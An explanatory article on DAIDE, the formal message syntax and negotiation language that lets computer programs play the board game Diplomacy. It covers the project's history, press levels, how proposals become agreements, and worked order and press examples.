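# DAIDE: the formal negotiation language for computer players of Diplomacy

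## What is DAIDE, and why did Diplomacy bots need a language?

The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) is a hobbyist project that lets computer programs, or bots, play the board game Diplomacy against one another and against people. A group of programmers started it in January 2002. They produced a server that runs the game, a protocol for connecting to the server, and a formal language that bots use to give orders to their pieces and negotiate with other players. Diplomacy players call the messages they send one another "press", and a no-press game is one that doesn't allow messages.

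A formal negotiation language is useful in Diplomacy, unlike in most board games, because the way the game settles fights means a player needs other players' help to survive.

### The rules in brief

In Allan Calhamer's game Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe just before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. "Power" means both the country and its player, human or bot. The board has 75 provinces of land and sea, and 34 of them are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it owns, so it grows by taking centres. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, leaving twelve unowned. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a power wins if it controls 18 centres, but the survivors can agree to share a draw.

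A game year has five phases: spring moves, spring retreats, fall moves, fall retreats, and a winter adjustment in which powers build or remove units to match their centres. Ownership of a centre changes only after the fall turn, so a unit that enters in spring and leaves in fall does not capture it. The players talk before each of the two movement phases, in private if they like. The printed rules forbid discussion before retreats and adjustments, but DAIDE makes that ban optional.

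After negotiating, each player secretly writes orders for all their units. The players then reveal their orders at the same time, so nobody can see a rival's move before choosing their own.

Every unit has the same strength, and a province holds only one unit, so a lone army can't dislodge another lone army. To win, the attacker needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. The supporting unit must be next to the contested province and able to move there itself, but it can belong to another power. The side with more strength wins, and if the strengths are equal, neither unit moves.

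### One contest, in English and in DAIDE

Suppose a German army stands in Burgundy and France wants it out. France has an army in Marseilles, which borders Burgundy. England has one in Belgium, which borders it too, and England has promised to help. The three powers write these orders:

| Power | In English | In DAIDE notation |
|---|---|---|
| France | The army in Marseilles moves to Burgundy | `((FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR)` |
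| England | The army in Belgium supports the French army's move from Marseilles to Burgundy | `((ENG AMY BEL) SUP (FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR)` |
| Germany | The army in Burgundy holds | `((GER AMY BUR) HLD)` |

The notation comes from the project's specification, *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax*. Each three-letter word is a token, one item of DAIDE vocabulary. The inner brackets identify a unit by its power, type (`AMY` or `FLT`) and province, and the token after them gives the instruction: `HLD` for hold, `MTO` for move to, `SUP` for support. A support order repeats the move it supports, or just names the supported unit if that unit is staying where it is.

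France attacks with a strength of two against one, so its army enters Burgundy and the German army must retreat or disband. The server then reports each order and its result. If this happened in the spring of 1902, the French line would read `ORD (SPR 1902) ((FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR) (SUC)`, where `SUC` means the order succeeded. The German line would end in `RET`, which means the unit must retreat.

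Germany could have saved Burgundy with a second army in the Ruhr. An attack from there on Belgium, `((GER AMY RUH) MTO BEL)`, cuts the English support even if the attack fails. France then attacks Burgundy with strength equal to the defence, so its move bounces (`BNC`), and the English order is marked `CUT`. A unit can cut support for an attack on its own province only by dislodging the supporter, so the army in Burgundy would have had to dislodge the English army from Belgium to have the same effect.

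France and England can also ruin the plan by themselves. If France changes its mind and sends the army to Gascony, the English support fails because France didn't make the move it was meant to support. If England secretly gives its army a different order, the French army fails to enter Burgundy, and France finds out why only when everyone reads the orders. So the two powers have to agree beforehand which unit will move where and which will support it, and each has to trust the other.

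The remaining orders follow the same pattern. If a fleet is in a province with two coasts, its coast must be specified, so `(RUS FLT (STP SCS))` is a Russian fleet on the south coast of St Petersburg. Fleets at sea can carry an army across water. To move an army from Yorkshire to Norway by way of the North Sea, the army's order is `((ENG AMY YOR) CTO NWY VIA (NTH))` and the fleet's is `((ENG FLT NTH) CVY (ENG AMY YOR) CTO NWY)`. A dislodged unit retreats with `RTO` or disbands with `DSB`. In winter a power builds a unit (`BLD`), removes one (`REM`) or waives a build (`WVE`).

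### Promises that do not bind

The rules don't require England to keep its word. Players may say anything during negotiations, and under the Renegade Game Studios rules even written agreements "do not bind" anyone. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, every order is legal even though Russia has lied to Germany by saying its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it, but Russia orders its army to hold, so neither German unit moves.

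A program cannot get around this with more calculation. Loeb, in *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers*, put the number of distinct opening moves at more than four quadrillion, against 20 in chess. Fabregues and Sierra (2009), in *A Testbed for Multiagent Systems*, estimated that a typical position has 30 units with about 15 possible orders each, and multiplied the two to get a branching factor of 450. That figure is far too low because the units all move at once, which allows 15^30 combinations, or roughly 2 followed by 35 zeros. They were still right to conclude that a program can hardly predict what its own orders will do without information about what the other players intend, and much of that information comes from talking to them.

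### Diplomat, the first serious negotiator

Loeb recounts a hobby legend that the first postal game of Diplomacy, in 1963, included an automaton that was eliminated by 1903 on the board's calendar. The game company Avalon Hill sold a computer version in the 1980s. Loeb considers the first serious attempt at a Diplomacy program to be Diplomat, which Sarit Kraus, Eithan Ephrati and Daniel Lehmann spent three years developing at the Hebrew University.

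According to Kraus and Lehmann's early account, *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* (1988), Diplomat could make proposals, evaluate and answer the ones it received, and watch the relations among other players for dangerous coalitions. A later paper on its methods, *Negotiation in a non-cooperative environment*, divides negotiation into choosing whom to negotiate with, judging suggestions and deciding how to offer them. The team designed a formal negotiation language for these suggestions. Diplomacy meets several of the conditions under which Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann considered negotiation worthwhile: cooperation needs precise coordination, the parties lack information, and the problem is too hard for one agent alone.

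Diplomat's developers, Kraus and Lehmann, reported in *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) that it consistently played better than human players. But its language was specific to that program. A shared language became necessary when someone wanted programs by different developers to play each other.

### Loeb's case for a common language

Danny Loeb, a mathematician in Bordeaux, started the Diplomacy Programming Project (DPP) in 1990. His argument for a common language began with the problem of testing programs. With seven players, an average program wins about one game in seven, so showing that a change has improved it takes three or four times as many games as it would in a two-player game. People cannot play that many. Human players also have preconceptions about computers, which in Loeb's experience influenced their choice of allies far more than anything on the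 board. Hiding the players' identities and forbidding messages removes this prejudice, but it also removes the negotiation Loeb wanted to study.

Loeb thought the easy option of playing a program against copies of itself was hopeless. A programmer could have the copies exchange a secret signal, ally, and eliminate everyone else. Even with an honest programmer, the copies would ally by accident. A sensible bot trusts a player whose advice is good, and it judges advice by comparing it with the moves it would have chosen itself. A copy suggests exactly those moves, so the bot trusts it.

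What remained was to test against programs that other groups had written with quite different techniques, and those programs would need some way to talk. Loeb ruled out natural language as a separate and difficult field of research. Instead the project defined the DPP Protocol, a simplified language with several dozen predicates, each with its grammar, a suggested meaning and examples. Here is France threatening England with war if it enters French home territory:

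`SND ENG (IFF DMZ(PAR BRE MAR) THN PCE ELS NOT(PCE))`

In English, the DPP message means that if you stay out of Paris, Brest and Marseilles, we have peace, and otherwise we do not. Anyone who has seen DAIDE press will recognise every token, but DAIDE changed the grammar. Its terms for peace and for a demilitarised zone list the powers concerned, whereas the reader of the DPP message has to infer them.

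Loeb reported that tests on transcripts of real negotiations showed the language could express nearly all the concepts players normally use. He conceded that a shared grammar does not guarantee how a program will behave, since somebody could write a "psychopathic program" that attacks only those who propose peace. Loeb expected such a program to be eliminated early, and expected most bots to begin by assuming that their partners would react normally.

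### Norman's server and the bots that could finally meet

The DPP's own program saw little play. It entered several no-press games on the "judges", the programs that ran Diplomacy by e-mail, and managed a three-way draw in one of them, according to *The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE) Project* by David Norman, who became DAIDE's main programmer. Norman thought the obstacle was the manual work needed to run such programs. He told Jim Burgess, in *Diplomacy World Interview with David Norman*, that the DPP program and a later hobby program, Sean Lorber's SeaNail, had each taken a huge amount of work, but a person had to type the results of every turn into them and send off the orders they produced.

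Norman wrote that nobody had previously tried to set up an environment where bots could easily compete without such help. That is a little unfair to Loeb, who had described a "Diplomat Interface" that launched programs, collected their orders, computed the results, carried messages between them and opened windows through which people could play. But Loeb was still hoping for other people's programs to connect to it, while DAIDE had ten bots by nine authors by the time of the Burgess interview.

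Convenience probably explains much of the difference. Norman's server communicates over TCP/IP, the standard internet protocol, so a bot can run on any machine and use any programming language. Norman also published a C++ framework that handled the routine work, so a bot that moved at random took about 100 additional lines of code. The server sends each bot a full definition of the map when it connects, partly to discourage programmers from hard-coding tricks for the standard board.

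Norman wrote the DAIDE Mapper for human players. It shows the board and lets them enter orders by pointing and clicking. They can also send press by choosing English phrases from a list, and the Mapper translates between the phrases and DAIDE's tokens. Seven people once played a whole game this way, negotiating only in DAIDE's language, to find its faults before bots began to use it. They found several, mostly questions that players could ask but not answer in the language. People also adopted the software for their own games. The Diplomatic Pouch's *The Real Time Diplomacy Hobby* describes how players who had struggled to finish live games by e-mail switched to the DAIDE server and Mapper from the start of 2003.

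Norman's official server ran only on Windows. Eric Wald wrote an independent server, Parlance, in Python to bring DAIDE to other systems, especially Linux. Parlance can run several games at once and accept commands from a remote administrator. It also accepts a slightly broader message syntax than Norman's server, which may therefore reject messages that work on Parlance.

### Three things under one name

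People use "DAIDE" for three things that are worth keeping apart.

Andrew Rose developed the communications protocol, which governs how bytes travel between a bot and the server. Norman's project page, *David's Diplomacy AI Page*, lists the protocol document separately from the syntax. Bots and the server send each token as a 16-bit number; the three-letter forms are for human readers.

A bot that doesn't negotiate needs only the game-management syntax, which it uses to join a game, learn the map, submit orders, receive results and keep track of deadlines. The orders in the Burgundy example are written in this syntax.

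The negotiation language covers what the powers can propose, ask and tell one another. It shares a specification with the game-management syntax and uses the same notation for units and orders, so a bot can propose a move in the same form it would use to submit one. But a bot can play no-press games without the negotiation language, and software can adopt the rest of DAIDE and negotiate in some other way. The research frameworks DipGame and BANDANA, often mentioned alongside DAIDE, have their own negotiation languages.

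### The press levels

The specification divides the negotiation language into press levels because Norman did not expect anyone to write a bot that could handle all of it at once. Each level includes all those below it. The server announces the level when a game starts. For example, `HLO (ENG) (1234) ((LVL 20) (MTL 1200))` means that the bot is playing England, its passcode for rejoining is 1234, the game is at level 20, and each movement turn lasts at most 1,200 seconds.

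| Level | Official name |
|---|---|
| 0 | No Press |
| 10 | Peace and Alliances |
| 20 | Order proposals |
| 30 | Multipart Arrangements |
| 40 | Sharing out the Supply Centres |
| 50 | Nested Multipart Arrangements |
| 60 | Queries and Insistences |
| 70 | Requests for suggestions |
| 80 | Accusations |
| 90 | Future discussions |
| 100 | Conditionals |
| 110 | Puppets and Favours |
| 120 | Forwarding Press |
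| 130 | Explanations |
| 8000 | Free Text Press |

Level 8000 appears in the body of the specification but not in the list at the front. It permits any string of ordinary text, so it abandons the formal language. Norman regarded 130 as the top level, and thought a player at that level could say most of what plain English allows, except small talk such as the weather.

The names and numbers come from a document that its editors were still revising. A copy of the DAIDE specification on a server at Delft University of Technology has the version number "0.178" and two dates jumbled together, evidently because someone saved the file with its tracked changes showing. Most likely, the editors were updating version 0.17, of 11 September 2009, to version 0.18, of 7 March 2010. Old and new wording are mixed throughout the text as well. The editors were replacing the word "offer" with "arrangement",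 DAIDE's term for the content of a proposal or statement, and the formal grammar places `FCT`, the token for stating a fact, at level "610" because the revision moved it from level 60 down to level 10.

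## How does a DAIDE message work, and when does a proposal become an agreement?

DAIDE's vocabulary grows with each press level, but the way messages travel and the conditions for an agreement stay almost the same from level 10, the lowest level with any press, to level 130. The DAIDE specification covers both in a few pages. Its rules have some gaps, so two bots that follow them could still finish the same conversation with different understandings of what they had agreed.

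### Tokens and brackets

Each token is sent as a 16-bit number, or two bytes. Each bracket and each number is also a token, and free text takes one token per character. The message `PRP (PCE (ENG FRA))`, which proposes peace between England and France, has eight tokens, or 16 bytes. *Source code for diplomacy.daide.requests* (Paquette, 2019) is part of an adapter that lets DAIDE bots play on a newer Diplomacy server. The code checks that a message has an even number of bytes, then splits it into pairs and looks up each pair.

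Only brackets give a message its structure, and the role of a bracketed group depends on its position. In `ALY (ENG FRA) VSS (GER)`, the first group lists the allies and the second lists the power they are allied against. If a bot sends a message with unmatched brackets, the server returns it with the token `PRN` in front. The returned copy still has unmatched brackets, so bots need a way to read it that doesn't depend on matching them.

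From level 10 up, the `HLO` message that announces the game's level can also limit when the players may talk:

`HLO (ENG) (1234) ((LVL 30) (MTL 1200) (NPR) (PTL 60))`

`NPR` forbids press during retreats (`NPB` would do the same for builds), and `PTL 60` stops all press 60 seconds before the movement deadline. In a 20-minute turn, players therefore have 19 minutes to negotiate and one final minute in which they can only change their orders. A bot may be entered in a game at a higher level than it was written for, and the specification requires it to handle this, even if only by replying that it doesn't understand.

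### From sender to recipient

All press passes through the server. To propose a three-way peace, England sends:

`SND (FRA GER) (PRP (PCE (ENG FRA GER)))`

England can also put a turn before the list of recipients, as in `SND (SPR 1902) (FRA GER) ...`. The server then refuses the message if the game has already moved on, which prevents a proposal meant for the spring from arriving in the fall. In either case the server gives England one of five answers:

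| Server's answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `YES` | The message has gone out. |
| `HUH` | The message contains a syntax error, or a token above the game's level. |
| `REJ` | The rules don't allow press at this moment, the stated turn is over, or the sender is out of the game or on its own list of recipients. |
| `CCD` | A recipient is in civil disorder, usually because it missed a deadline or lost its connection. |
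| `OUT` | A recipient is out of the game. |

After a `CCD` or an `OUT`, nobody on the list receives the message. England has to take the missing power off the list and send the message again.

With `HUH`, the server returns the message and inserts the token `ERR` immediately before the first token it could not accept. Suppose England tries to propose an order in a level 10 game, where `XDO`, the token for proposing orders, is not yet available. It gets back:

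`HUH (SND (FRA) (PRP (ERR XDO ((ENG AMY BEL) HLD))))`

At level 20 the same message would have gone through.

France and Germany receive the peace proposal as `FRM (ENG) (FRA GER) (PRP (PCE (ENG FRA GER)))`. The first group identifies the sender and the second lists everyone the message went to, so France knows that Germany has the same proposal. The specification's appendix also includes a number after the sender's name, which the main text leaves out. The number is probably left over from an earlier version that numbered the messages.

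Servers differ in how closely they check the press. David Norman's server has a separate module for checking syntax, and Norman published its source code on *David's Diplomacy AI Page*. In Paquette's adapter, the code that reads `SND` messages checks the turn, the recipients and the presence of one bracketed message, and stores the contents of that message as raw bytes.

### Proposals and replies

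The adapter is part of a Python package called diplomacy. The package's documentation lists the four kinds of press message (`PRP`, `CCL`, `FCT` and `TRY`) and four replies (`YES`, `REJ`, `BWX` and `HUH`) that DAIDE provides at level 10.

`PRP` proposes an arrangement. A power that receives the proposal can accept with `YES`, reject with `REJ`, refuse to answer with `BWX` (short for "none of your business"), or reply `HUH` to say that it didn't understand. The last three are nearly equivalent for a bot waiting for an agreement. A bot called Albert treats both `BWX` and `HUH` as rejections, according to *Coding Press*, a set of programming notes that its developer last revised in 2013.

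As messages have no numbers, a reply shows what it is answering by repeating the whole message. France accepts the peace with:

`SND (ENG GER) (YES (PRP (PCE (ENG FRA GER))))`

Under the specification, the repeated part should be identical to the message France received, but this is easy to get wrong. SHADE-AI's *DAIDE++*, a Python parser for the language, sorts lists of powers alphabetically, so `ALY (GER FRA) VSS (TUR ITA)` becomes `ALY ( FRA GER ) VSS ( ITA TUR )`. If a bot builds its replies from the parser's output and the proposer compares messages token by token, the proposer will not recognise the acceptance.

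The server and the players also use some of the same tokens for different purposes. When England receives `YES (SND (FRA GER) (PRP ...))`, the server has delivered its proposal, but no player has accepted it. France's acceptance arrives as `FRM (FRA) (ENG GER) (YES (PRP ...))`. If a programmer confuses the two, the bot will treat every proposal it sends as accepted.

### When a bot does not understand

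A bot that sends `HUH` to another player marks the problem as the server does, by putting `ERR` before the first token it can't handle. It should then immediately send `TRY` with a list of all the tokens it can process. If it can't negotiate at all, it sends an empty list, `TRY ()`. Bots must not answer a `HUH` or a `TRY` with a `HUH`, since two limited bots could otherwise send each other `HUH` forever.

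A programmer can write one fixed `TRY` list and use it in every game, because the server removes any tokens above the game's level before passing the list on. If a bot in a level 30 game includes `SCD`, a level 40 token for sharing out supply centres, the other players receive the list without it. The server may also change the order of the tokens. In any other press message, a token above the game's level makes the server refuse the whole message.

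`TRY` gives only a rough picture of what a bot can do, because it only lists tokens. A bot can't use it to say that it handles two proposals joined by `AND` but not five. The specification's lists of permitted tokens also omit `CHO` and `BCC`, which are introduced at levels 50 and 120, so a bot that understands those tokens can't announce it. Other bots can still make use of the list. According to *Coding Press*, Albert keeps the most recent `TRY` from each player and restricts itself to those tokens, but it does not look for the `ERR` in a `HUH`.

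### The conditions for an agreement

When England proposes an arrangement to France and Germany, it becomes an agreement only if both reply `YES` to England and to each other. If France accepted in a private message to England, Germany could not know whether the arrangement was in force. Agreements among many powers therefore take many messages. For a proposal to all six other powers, the server delivers the proposal and each of the six replies to six recipients, which makes 42 deliveries.

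A proposal becomes an agreement when all the powers that receive it accept, whether or not it concerns them. For example, England could propose to France alone that a German army hold in Munich, and France could reply `YES`. Read literally, the rule makes this an agreement, although neither power can give orders to the German army and Germany may not know about it.

Most arrangements apply to a single turn, but some, such as peace, continue indefinitely. Both kinds are timed from when the proposal was sent. If England offers in spring 1902 to support a French move that season and France says `YES` in the fall, France has accepted help with a move that is already over. Under the specification, powers should not make such agreements or accept a proposal that someone has already breached, but there is no deadline for replies. France could accept a peace offer a year late, provided nobody had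 broken the peace in the meantime, and the agreement would count from when the offer was sent.

Because messages can cross, players also need to agree on which came first. The server guarantees that all powers see messages in the same order, but each power must order its own message by when the server confirms it, not when it was sent. If a power sends a message and then receives one from France before the confirmation arrives, France's message came first.

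### Agreeing on the opposite, or on nothing

Two tokens turn an arrangement into something else, and they are easy to mix up. Both can go in front of any arrangement. `NOT` makes an agreement that something will not happen, and `NAR` makes an agreement that there is no agreement about it. England's support for the French attack on Burgundy shows the difference:

| Arrangement | What it means | How England could breach it |
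|---|---|---|
| `XDO ((ENG AMY BEL) SUP (FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR)` | England will give the support. | By giving the army any other order |
| `NOT (XDO ((ENG AMY BEL) SUP (FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR))` | England will not give the support. | By giving the support |
| `NAR (XDO ((ENG AMY BEL) SUP (FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR))` | England may give the support or not. | It can't |

Players mostly use `NAR` to undo an earlier agreement. If England has promised the support and France then accepts a `NAR`, England can do as it likes with the army. If France accepts a `NOT` instead, England's earlier promise is replaced by a promise not to give the support, and England would break the new agreement by giving it.

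A rejection doesn't create an agreement or cancel an earlier one. If France proposes the support and England replies `REJ`, any earlier agreement about that army still stands.

The specification says players should not use double negatives, but its formal grammar allows `NOT` before an arrangement that already begins with `NOT`. A server that follows the grammar will therefore not reject a double negative.

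### Withdrawing and overriding

A power can take back a proposal with `CCL` until the others complete the agreement. `CCL` has no effect after that, or on a message that was never meant to lead to an agreement, such as a statement of fact.

A recipient that has said `YES` can also withdraw it until the last of the others replies, but the specification is unclear about how. It gives the form of a withdrawal as `CCL (press_message)`, but the formal grammar classes `YES` as a reply, and replies are not press messages. The obvious way to write the withdrawal is `CCL (YES (PRP ...))`, which a strict server would therefore refuse. Albert's developer doesn't seem to have known of the option, since *Coding Press* states that there is "no mechanism for cancelling" a reply. If a player sent Albert a `YES` and then a `REJ` to the same proposal, the plan was for Albert to ignore the `REJ` and wait for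 a new proposal.

A later agreement takes precedence over an earlier one that conflicts with it, so the parties to an agreement can replace it with a new one. But the rule doesn't require the two agreements to have the same parties. For example, England could promise France the support into Burgundy, and then agree with Germany on a `NOT` for the same order. Read literally, the rule would release England from the first agreement without France knowing. The editors can hardly have meant that, but a bot that applied the rule mechanically would treat its promise to France as void.

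The specification also leaves open what happens when the later agreement ends. Albert's developer had to invent a rule, described in *Coding Press*, based on how long each agreement lasts. The new agreement cancels the old one if it lasts at least as long; otherwise it is an exception, and the old one resumes afterwards. For example, if England and France have agreed to keep out of the English Channel, and then agree that a French fleet may enter it this spring, Albert would expect the fleet to leave again.

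In the notes' example of the first case, England and France divide up some supply centres, with Holland going to England. They later agree that France should have Holland, then cancel that second agreement with a `NAR`. Albert now treats Holland as belonging to neither of them. Another programmer could just as reasonably have decided that the original division came back into force, in which case an English bot would move into Holland on the assumption that France had agreed to it.

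All these methods except withdrawing an offer in time need the other side's consent, but `FCT` does not. Players use it to state that an arrangement is true, either to pass on information or to override an agreement on their own. England can send France `FCT (PCE (ENG GER))` to say that England and Germany are at peace, which may be a lie. It can send `FCT (NOT (PCE (ENG FRA)))` to say that its peace with France is over. The specification defines no replies to `FCT`, since there is nothing to accept. Before the editors moved the token down from level 60, players at lower levels could not give notice this way.

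### A complete exchange

As in the earlier Burgundy example, Germany has an army in Burgundy, France has one in Marseilles and England has one in Belgium, but England now wants all three powers to keep out of Burgundy. The game is at level 30, so players may use `AND` to join several arrangements into one proposal, but the German bot's programmer implemented the language only up to level 20. `DMZ` is the token for a demilitarised zone.

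| Step | From | To | Press | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | England | France, Germany | `PRP (AND (PCE (ENG FRA GER)) (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR)))` | England proposes peace and an empty Burgundy as a package. |
| 2 | France | England, Germany | `YES (PRP (AND (PCE (ENG FRA GER)) (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR))))` | France accepts. |
| 3 | Germany | England | `HUH (PRP (ERR AND (PCE (ENG FRA GER)) (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR))))` | Germany doesn't understand `AND`. |
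| 4 | Germany | England | `TRY (PRP PCE ALY VSS DRW SLO NOT NAR YES REJ BWX CCL FCT XDO DMZ)` | Germany lists the tokens it can process. |
| 5 | England | France, Germany | `PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR))` | England proposes the demilitarised zone alone. |
| 6 | Germany | England, France | `YES (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR)))` | Germany accepts. |
| 7 | France | England, Germany | `YES (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR)))` | France accepts, which completes the agreement. |
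| 8 | England | France, Germany | `CCL (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR)))` | England tries to withdraw, too late. |

France's `YES` in step 2 creates no agreement, because Germany never accepted the package. France and England are therefore not at peace, although both wanted to be. If England still wants peace with France, it has to propose it separately.

The steps follow the order in which the messages reached the server. England's bot may well have sent its withdrawal (`CCL`) before it knew of France's acceptance. But France's `YES` reached the server first, so England receives it before the server's confirmation of the `CCL`. France and Germany see the two messages in the same order, so all three powers can work out that the agreement stands.

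England can still withdraw by sending `FCT (NAR (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR)))`, which declares that there is no longer any arrangement about Burgundy. The specification also leaves open whether France and Germany would then still be obliged to each other to keep out.

### What the server leaves to the players

Suppose England lets the agreement stand and France breaks it. France submits an order for its army in Marseilles, `SUB ((FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR)`, and the server replies with `THX ((FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR) (MBV)`. `MBV` stands for "might be valid" and means that the order is acceptable. The server has 17 other notes for faulty orders, such as `FAR` when the destination is not adjacent and `NYU` when the unit belongs to someone else, but none for an order that breaks an agreement. The server checked the grammar of the messages containing France's promise and passed them on, but it did not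 record the promise.

Even an agreement to end the game has no effect by itself. After every surviving power accepts `PRP (DRW)`, a proposal for a draw, each must also send the server a separate `DRW` command in the same turn, because the server discards these commands when the turn ends. Any power can therefore accept the proposal and still prevent the draw by not sending the command.

A grammatically correct proposal can still make no sense. For example, the documentation of SHADE-AI's parser includes `PRP (AND (SLO (ENG)) (SLO (GER)) (SLO (RUS)))`, which proposes that England, Germany and Russia each win the game alone. No game can end that way, but the parser is right to accept the message because its grammar is correct.

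Each bot has to keep its own record of what everyone has agreed and compare it with the orders that the server publishes after each turn. A bot that loses its connection can rejoin and request the current position and the results of any earlier turn. It can't request old press, and the server doesn't resend messages lost when the connection broke. If one of those was the last `YES` to a proposal, the other powers will treat the proposal as agreed, but the rejoined bot will have no record of the agreement.

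## What can bots propose at levels 10 to 50?

At level 10, bots can propose four arrangements that name only powers. By level 50, they can propose eleven, which can also cover orders, provinces and long-term plans. Any of these can go inside a `PRP`, and the other powers answer as already described.

| Level | Form | Meaning | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | `PCE (power power …)` | The listed powers are at peace. | Continuous |
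| 10 | `ALY (power …) VSS (power …)` | The first group is allied against the second. | Continuous |
| 10 | `DRW` | The game ends in a draw. | Current turn |
| 10 | `SLO (power)` | The named power wins alone. | Current turn |
| 20 | `XDO (order)` | A unit's owner gives it this order. | The next turn in which that type of order is valid |
| 20 | `DMZ (power …) (province …)` | The listed powers keep out of the listed provinces. | Continuous |
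| 30 | `AND (arrangement) (arrangement) …` | All of the parts | As for each part |
| 30 | `ORR (arrangement) (arrangement) …` | At least one of the parts | As for each part |
| 40 | `SCD (power centre …) …` | The powers divide supply centres in this way. | Long-term, with no date |
| 40 | `OCC (unit) …` | A power places a unit in a certain province. | Long-term, with no date |
| 50 | `CHO (minimum maximum) (arrangement) …` | A number of the parts within these limits | As for each part |

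`DRW` and `SLO` last one turn only because the DAIDE specification gives them no duration of their own, and one turn is the default.

### A position for England and France

Suppose it is spring 1903, and these are the units that matter:

| Power | Units |
|---|---|
| England | Fleets in London, the North Sea and the Helgoland Bight |
| France | A fleet in Brest and armies in Picardy and Munich |
| Germany | Armies in Belgium and Kiel |

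France already owns Munich. Germany owns Belgium and Kiel, as well as Holland, Denmark and Berlin, which are empty. Its other units are too far away to interfere this turn.

France wants Belgium, and England wants the German army out of Kiel, because from there it could retake Holland or Denmark. France can attack Belgium from Picardy and England can attack Kiel from the Helgoland Bight, but each attack needs support from a unit that borders the target. The French army in Munich borders Kiel but not Belgium, and the English fleet in the North Sea borders Belgium but not Kiel, so each power has the unit that the other needs.

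They also have a reason to distrust each other, because a fleet in the English Channel can attack either London or Brest.

### Level 10: peace, alliances and the end of the game

At level 10, England and France can agree on their relationship, but they can't mention a province or a unit. England can offer France peace by sending `PRP (PCE (ENG FRA))`. A peace can include two or more surviving powers.

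The specification defines peace only vaguely and doesn't list what it forbids. A French attack on London would clearly break it, but a French fleet in the Channel might not. *Coding Press* says the bot Albert counts two kinds of move by the other power as a breach: entering a province that contains one of Albert's units or supply centres, and entering a province where the only neighbouring centres are Albert's, such as Wales when Albert is England. The Channel also borders Brest, so Albert would apparently tolerate a French fleet there. Another bot playing England could treat the same move as a breach.

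`PRP (ALY (ENG FRA) VSS (GER))` proposes an alliance between England and France against Germany. The specification doesn't define what allies have to do, or whether they are automatically at peace with each other. Albert treats an alliance as an extension of peace, but doesn't require allies to do anything in particular to maintain it. It is safer for England and France to agree on peace separately, because their programmers may have interpreted alliances differently. The formal grammar also allows an alliance with one member, `ALY (ENG) VSS (GER)`, which seems to mean that England is declaring Germany its enemy.

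The other two arrangements concern the game's result. `PRP (DRW)` proposes a draw among all the survivors. If the server has announced the option `PDA` (partial draws allowed), England can propose a draw that leaves some of them out, as in `PRP (DRW (ENG FRA))`. The game ends in a partial draw only if every surviving power, including those left out, sends the server the same list. The specification contradicts itself about whether a proposal can include this list. Its main text allows it, but its formal grammar allows the list only in the command to the server. A server that followed the grammar strictly would accept the command for a two-way draw but refuse any message proposing one.

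`PRP (SLO (ENG))` proposes that England win the game. There is no order for winning, so France could carry out its side only by moving its units to help England reach 18 centres. The one-turn default makes little sense here because ownership of centres changes after the fall turn, so if England sends the proposal in spring, it literally concerns a turn in which nobody can win. Albert's developer didn't spend much effort on the token. Albert accepts the proposal if Albert is the proposed winner and rejects it otherwise.

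### Level 20: a single order, or an empty province

Level 20 lets the two powers discuss Belgium. England can offer its support:

`PRP (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))`

If France sent this message to England, it would be a request. The language has no separate forms for "I will" and "will you?", so the recipient has to check who owns the unit.

An `XDO` concerns submitting an order, whether or not the order succeeds. If France agrees to `XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)`, submits the order and the army bounces, France has still kept its promise.

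The type of order determines which turn a promise applies to. Holds, moves, supports and convoys apply to the next movement turn, retreats and disbandments to the next retreat turn, and builds, removals and waived builds to the next adjustment turn. England and France can agree in spring on what England will build in winter. For example, France might send `PRP (XDO ((ENG AMY LVP) BLD))` because it prefers a new English army in Liverpool to another fleet. But they can't yet agree on a support for the fall, because the promise would apply to the spring movement turn. They have to wait until fall, or play at level 90, which introduces dated promises.

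Retreats are also awkward, because an agreed retreat can end up applying to a later turn than intended. In a game that forbids press during retreats, France and England have to agree beforehand where a dislodged unit would go, say with `XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) RTO BUR)`. The server skips a retreat turn when no unit has to retreat. Read literally, the promise then applies to the next retreat turn that takes place, possibly years later, when Burgundy may be a bad place to retreat to.

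For the Channel, England can propose a demilitarised zone, `PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH))`. It forbids more than moving in. Each listed power must:

- remove any units it already has in the province
- not order a unit to move there
- not support a unit into it
- not convoy a unit to it
- not retreat there
- not build there

The ban on support applies to other powers' units too, so England couldn't support an Italian fleet into the Channel. But Italy and Germany are free to enter, because the agreement binds only the powers it lists. If a German fleet entered, England and France would not be allowed to attack it there until they cancelled or changed the agreement. A bot that proposes a demilitarised zone to protect its coast should take this into account.

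A DMZ's ban on building matters only in a power's home centres, the only places it can build. England might propose `DMZ (FRA) (BRE)`, which binds France alone. France would have to move its fleet out of Brest and could not build another one there. That would reassure England more than an empty Channel would, but France would want something in return.

A `DMZ` arrangement bars every power in the first list from every province in the second, so `DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH)` is a fair exchange in a single arrangement. Keeping England out of Picardy and France out of Wales takes two arrangements, because `DMZ (ENG FRA) (PIC WAL)` would also bar France from Picardy, where it already has an army.

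### Level 30: both supports or neither

At level 20, England has to propose the two supports separately. If it offers its own help in Belgium and asks for French help in Kiel, France can accept the offer and reject the request. England then owes France a support and gets none in return. England could wait to make its offer until France has agreed to the request, but then France would take the same risk.

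`AND` solves this by joining the supports in one proposal that France must accept or reject as a group:

`PRP (AND (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) SUP (ENG FLT HEL) MTO KIE)))`

If France replies `YES`, both supports are agreed. If it rejects the proposal, neither is.

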